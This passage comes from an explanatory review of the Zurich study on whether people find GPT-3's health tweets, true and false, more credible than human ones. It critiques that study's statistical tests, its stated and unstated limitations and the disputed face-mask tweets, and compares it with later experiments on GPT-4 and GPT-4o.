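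GPT-3's performance is also a poor guide to newer models. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 models on Reddit posts about cancer. Its researchers selected two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which each detected 98% of the misinformation. GPT-3's task was different, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

### The statistical tests

Spitale and colleagues compared the four types of tweet with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). This test calculates

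F = variation between the group averages ÷ variation within the groups

A large F is unlikely if the groups really have the same average. You can't tell from F which groups differ, so the researchers then used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of groups. With four types, there are six pairs. If six independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. Tukey's test sets a stricter threshold for each pair to keep that overall chance at 5%.

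A one-way ANOVA is meant for independent groups, such as four sets of people who each read one type of tweet, but in this survey the same people read all or most of the types. The preprint's sample-size calculation also assumes independent groups, and the preprint describes the study as running on "two independent samples". When the same people take part in several conditions, *Partitioning for Enhanced Statistical Power and Noise Reduction* recommends a repeated-measures ANOVA, which removes differences between individuals before comparing the conditions.

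The effect of this choice follows from the formula for the variance of a difference between two scores, A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if people who do well on one type also tend to do well on the other. A test for independent groups leaves out this term, so it overestimates the uncertainty in that case. Suppose that scores for both kinds of false tweet have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.3. A difference of 0.03 is then 2.8 standard errors from zero in the independent test, but 3.3 in the paired one. The mistake probably made the published P values too large, which does not weaken the main findings.

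The researchers also compared the confidence ratings using a test for independent groups, Welch's t test, although the same people answered before and after. The changes were so large that a paired test would almost certainly confirm them.

A standard repeated-measures ANOVA would not have been ideal either, because it needs a score from every person for every type. A mixed-effects logistic regression could have used all 7,667 assessments and accounted for differences among participants and among tweets. Leaving out the differences among tweets is the more serious problem, because about 35 people judged each tweet and their answers are not independent evidence about GPT-3's writing in general. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example of this kind of error, using ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating them as 20 independent values gives a P value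 of 0.00000027, while the correct analysis gives 0.287.

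## Which limits did the authors acknowledge, and which did they leave out?

The January 2023 preprint had no section on limitations. Spitale and colleagues added one to the journal article, where they acknowledge five limits: the large sample, the missing context around each tweet, the choice of participants, the choice of human tweets, and the chance that an AI wrote some of those tweets. They do not discuss how few tweets the results are based on or how two disputable labels affected the main comparison. They also do not consider how the survey's framing and its even mix of true and false tweets may have influenced the answers.

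### Do small differences matter at scale?

Spitale and colleagues warn that their "relatively large sample size" made small differences highly significant, and that readers should be cautious about the size of the effects. The reason for caution is the small gap between the two scores, 0.92 and 0.89. A large sample is not itself a flaw, because it makes estimates more precise, and this one was not especially large for the primary hypothesis, where it gave only about 80% power.

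Spitale and colleagues nevertheless argue that when many messages circulate, even a small difference in effectiveness can have a substantial impact on public health, and that more capable models such as GPT-4 could widen the difference. At the published rates, people would accept organic false tweets 80,000 times in a million readings, and GPT-3's false tweets 110,000 times. Whether the extra 30,000 cases would do harm depends on what people read and what they do afterwards.

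The argument assumes that many people come across such tweets. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) dispute this in *Misinformation reloaded?*, citing evidence that the average internet user sees very little misinformation and that a small, very active group consumes most of it. They think demand limits its spread more than supply does. They add that reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. In the Zurich survey, GPT-3's advantage was larger for true tweets (12 percentage points) than for false ones (three). Simon and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and they accept that the harm could be greater elsewhere.

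AI could also do harm without writing more convincing text. If cheap AI tweets were no more credible than human ones but doubled the number of times people read false claims, people would accept false claims another 80,000 times for every million original readings, far more than the 30,000 added by GPT-3's higher credibility. The survey measured only credibility, so it cannot show how likely such a doubling is.

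The authors also assume that people act on the accuracy judgements they make in a survey. Some of those judgements were guesses, and the survey did not include questions about whether participants would share the tweet or follow its advice. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, asked 988 people in the United States about both accuracy and sharing. The two answers were only weakly correlated (0.162). Participants found the AI-written claims less accurate than the human-written ones but were about equally willing to share both (11.9% and 11.6%). A small difference in credibility may therefore have no effect on how far a claim spreads.

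### Context, participants and the human tweets

Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that they showed each tweet without the account's history, profile picture or other context that readers might use to spot disinformation. They present this as a lack of realism, but it may also have put the organic tweets at a disadvantage, because GPT-3 wrote each tweet to stand alone, while people often write theirs as part of a conversation. The true tweet about a stepmother who died after trusting homeopathy begins with "Thanks" and mentions "all this stuff", so it was probably a reply. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw it judged it accurate. More might have done so if they had seen the conversation.

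The authors also note that they studied only English-speaking Facebook users, and suggest repeating the work in other regions and cultures. Their participants were an even narrower group, because all had chosen to click on an advertisement for a test. People who enjoy such tests may be better than average at spotting false claims.

The choice of organic tweets matters most for the authors' practical advice. They propose that GPT-3 should write health messages and trained people should check them, reversing the usual plan in which people write and AI checks. But they compared GPT-3 with random Twitter users, who are not professional communicators. They acknowledge this and suggest comparing GPT-3's tweets with those from public health institutions, which could confirm or refute their proposal.

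They do not extend the point to disinformation, although it applies there too, because organised campaigns hire people to write falsehoods. Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 people around the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. GPT-3's falsehoods might be more convincing than a random Twitter user's but less convincing than a paid propagandist's.

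The possibility that AI wrote some of the organic tweets is the least serious of the five limits. The pilot began in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI-written tweets were probably still rare. Spitale and colleagues cite an estimate that bots post 20 to 29% of the content on Twitter, but a bot can post text that a person wrote. Any AI tweets among the organic ones would also have made the two groups more alike, so if AI wrote one in ten organic tweets, a true difference of 0.033 would have been measured as 0.03.

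The journal article contains one more caution outside the limitations section, about GPT-3 as a fact-checker. GPT-3 judged tweets one at a time, while the human figure is an average over participants who each judged several. This difference probably had little effect, because Qualtrics showed all the tweets about equally often.

### Can 55 tweets represent GPT-3?

Spitale and colleagues draw conclusions about GPT-3's disinformation in general, but their participants saw only 55 examples of it. Recruiting 7,000 people instead of 697 would have shown more precisely how convincing those tweets were, but not how convincing other disinformation tweets from GPT-3 would be.

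To find out whether a difference is likely to hold for new tweets, researchers can treat the tweet as the unit of analysis. They give each tweet a single score, the share of people who judged it correctly, and compare the two sets of 55 scores. The uncertainty then depends on how much the scores vary from tweet to tweet:

standard error of the difference = √(SD₁² ÷ 55 + SD₂² ÷ 55)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the scores within each type of tweet.

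Spitale and colleagues did analyse the results by tweet, in a supplementary figure of the preprint, and they describe them as comparable with the results by participant. In both analyses, participants recognised false tweets better than true ones and had the most trouble with organic true tweets. But the overall difference between organic and synthetic tweets was highly significant by participant (0.82 for organic, 0.87 for synthetic, P < 0.0001) and not significant by tweet. The study therefore does not establish that people would judge a new set of GPT-3's tweets more accurately than a new set of human ones.

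For the primary hypothesis, the caption places organic false tweets above synthetic false ones but gives no P value for that comparison. Organic false tweets scored higher than synthetic ones on only five of the 11 topics, which is a reason for doubt. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, accepts the finding for the short texts in the survey, but not as evidence that AI is more persuasive on all health topics or in all forms of communication.

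### The face-mask tweets

The two near-duplicate tweets about masks may account for most of the difference between organic and synthetic disinformation. Both warn that wearing a face mask "may give you a false sense of security" and stop you from taking other precautions against COVID-19. They are the only false tweets on the preprint's list of tweets that readers most often judged accurate.

According to the caption, the listed tweets scored above 0.75, which must mean that more than 75% of readers called them accurate. If the score were the share of readers who recognised a tweet as false, most of the 110 false tweets would have been on the list.

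The shared wording suggests that GPT-3 wrote both tweets, although Twitter users also copy each other's posts. The scores for mask safety are stronger evidence. On that topic, organic false tweets had the highest score of the four types and synthetic false tweets the lowest. If both tweets had been organic, the five organic false tweets could have averaged at most (2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.70, which would be strangely low for the type that people recognised best.

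If GPT-3 did write both mask tweets, removing them would nearly eliminate the difference between its false tweets and the organic ones. Its 55 false tweets averaged 0.89, for a total of 48.95, and each mask tweet contributed between 0 and 0.25 to that total. The other 53 would therefore average between 0.914 (48.45 ÷ 53) and 0.924 (48.95 ÷ 53), compared with 0.92 for the organic false tweets. Spitale and colleagues did not make this calculation, but readers could check it against the raw data in the study's repository. If GPT-3 wrote only one of the two, removing both would leave the difference at about 0.03.

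The mask tweets also affect the missing P value. Two scores of 0.25 in a group that averages 0.89 produce a standard deviation of at least about 0.13, even if the other 53 tweets all have the same score. Even if the organic false tweets did not vary at all, which is unrealistic, the standard error would be about 0.017, and the difference of 0.03 would be at most about 1.8 standard errors from zero. Significance requires about 1.96 in a simple comparison of two groups and about 2.6 in Tukey's test with four groups. If GPT-3 wrote both mask tweets, the result for the primary hypothesis is therefore almost certainly not significant when analyzed by tweet.

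It is also doubtful whether the two tweets were false. The news agency AFP reported in *Wear masks in public, says WHO in new coronavirus advice* (2020) that Tedros, WHO's director-general, had warned that masks should not lure people into a false sense of security and could not replace physical distancing and hand hygiene. WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (5 June 2020) lists the same risk among the potential harms of having health workers wear masks throughout their shifts.

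WHO recommended masks as part of a wider set of measures and did not present this warning as a reason to avoid them. Someone could read the two tweets as advice against wearing a mask, and the authors' definition of disinformation includes misleading content, so their label is defensible. But the preprint's rule was to use only tweets that were clearly true or false. Participants lost points for calling these two accurate, even though WHO had given the same warning.

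### A suspicious audience and an unusual feed

Participants in the Zurich study had to judge whether each tweet was true and whether an AI wrote it, which people scrolling through social media do not usually do. This task, and the advertisement that had told them about it, probably made them more critical of all four types of tweet. They accepted only 8% of the organic false tweets and 11% of GPT-3's false ones, which left little room for a difference between the two. The difference might be larger or absent among less suspicious readers.

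Bashardoust and colleagues did not tell their participants that the claims were false or that AI had written any of them. Those participants accepted 49.6% of the human-written claims and 36.3% of the AI-written ones. The two studies also differed in their material, rating scales and recruitment, so the instructions cannot explain the whole gap between their results. Still, researchers who tell participants that a survey is about spotting misinformation are likely to underestimate how often people believe it.

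The even split between true and false tweets is another departure from ordinary reading. Suppose someone reads 1,000 tweets, of which 50 are false, and judges them at the published rates:

| Author of all 1,000 tweets | False tweets accepted | True tweets rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 4 | 266 | 270 |
| GPT-3 | 5.5 | 152 | 157.5 |

In such a feed, nearly all of readers' mistakes would be rejections of accurate tweets, and GPT-3's tweets would lead to far fewer of them. The totals show how much more weight the survey's 50:50 mix gave to the result on false tweets. They are not a forecast, because people who expected less misinformation would probably trust more of what they read.

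### Later experiments with newer models

Bashardoust and colleagues found the opposite of the Zurich result. On average, their participants rated the AI-written falsehoods 19.67% lower for accuracy than the human-written ones. All 20 claims concerned COVID-19. The researchers took the ten human-written claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study. They generated the other ten with GPT-4, using a prompt that asked only for an incorrect statement about COVID-19.

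The researchers suggest that the type of text explains the contrast. Grammatical errors may give away false tweets by ordinary users, while news is usually free of them, whoever writes it. Selection is at least as plausible an explanation, because in both studies the more heavily selected texts were the more credible ones. Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that have already attracted attention, so the human claims in the GPT-4 study had probably been selected for popular appeal, while the model was not instructed to be convincing. The Zurich researchers had tuned GPT-3's settings and removed its failures, and they compared the results with tweets from random users.

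Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, matched their human and AI items more closely. They started from real and fake news items about the war in Ukraine and gave each headline to GPT-4o, which wrote a short item with a similar title and made a picture for it. About 27,000 people in 27 European countries then rated eight items each, two of every type, without knowing where the items came from. No one saw both the human and the AI version of a story.

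Participants rated the AI items slightly more credible than the human ones, at 2.40 against 2.34 on a four-point scale, although Stefkovics and Gere had predicted that the AI items would seem less credible. For fake items alone, the averages were 2.19 and 2.14 in countries that do not border Russia or Ukraine, and 2.13 and 2.08 in those that do. The difference between human and AI items was minimal throughout, with little systematic variation between countries. The Zurich team studied only English speakers, but these results make that limitation less of a concern, at least for Europe.

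| Study | AI model | Material | AI falsehoods compared with human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | 220 tweets on 11 science topics | Slightly more credible (11% and 8% accepted) |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | GPT-4 | 20 false claims about COVID-19 | Less credible (36.3% and 49.6% accepted) |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o | 24 news items about the war in Ukraine | Slightly more credible (by 0.05 points out of 4) |

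Stefkovics and Gere had more participants but still tested few texts, using only 24 items. Their statistical model accounts for differences between participants and between countries, but not between items, and they acknowledge that their results may reflect the particular headlines or AI outputs they used. Readers may also have reacted more to the pictures than to the writing.

Later studies agree better with the Zurich result on whether people can recognise AI text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl tested six models in *Can Humans Tell?*, and participants' average ratings for all six were close to the midpoint between "machine" and "human". However, this evidence is weak because nearly all the texts came from AI and the reported numbers are inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people who each rated at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgements.

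Williams and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave 13 models and a group of people the same instructions for writing news articles, account profiles, posts and replies for an election disinformation campaign. Each of the 2,340 British participants then labelled texts by one model and by people as "human" or "AI". For nine of the models, participants attributed more than half of the texts to a person. The highest shares were 62% for Meta's Llama 3 and 59% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, close to the 63% for GPT-3 in the Zurich study. This test was harder for the models because each participant saw 15 texts by the same model at every stage and could learn its style. Williams and colleagues did not ask whether participants believed the texts, so their results support the finding that AI text passes as human but not the finding about credibility.
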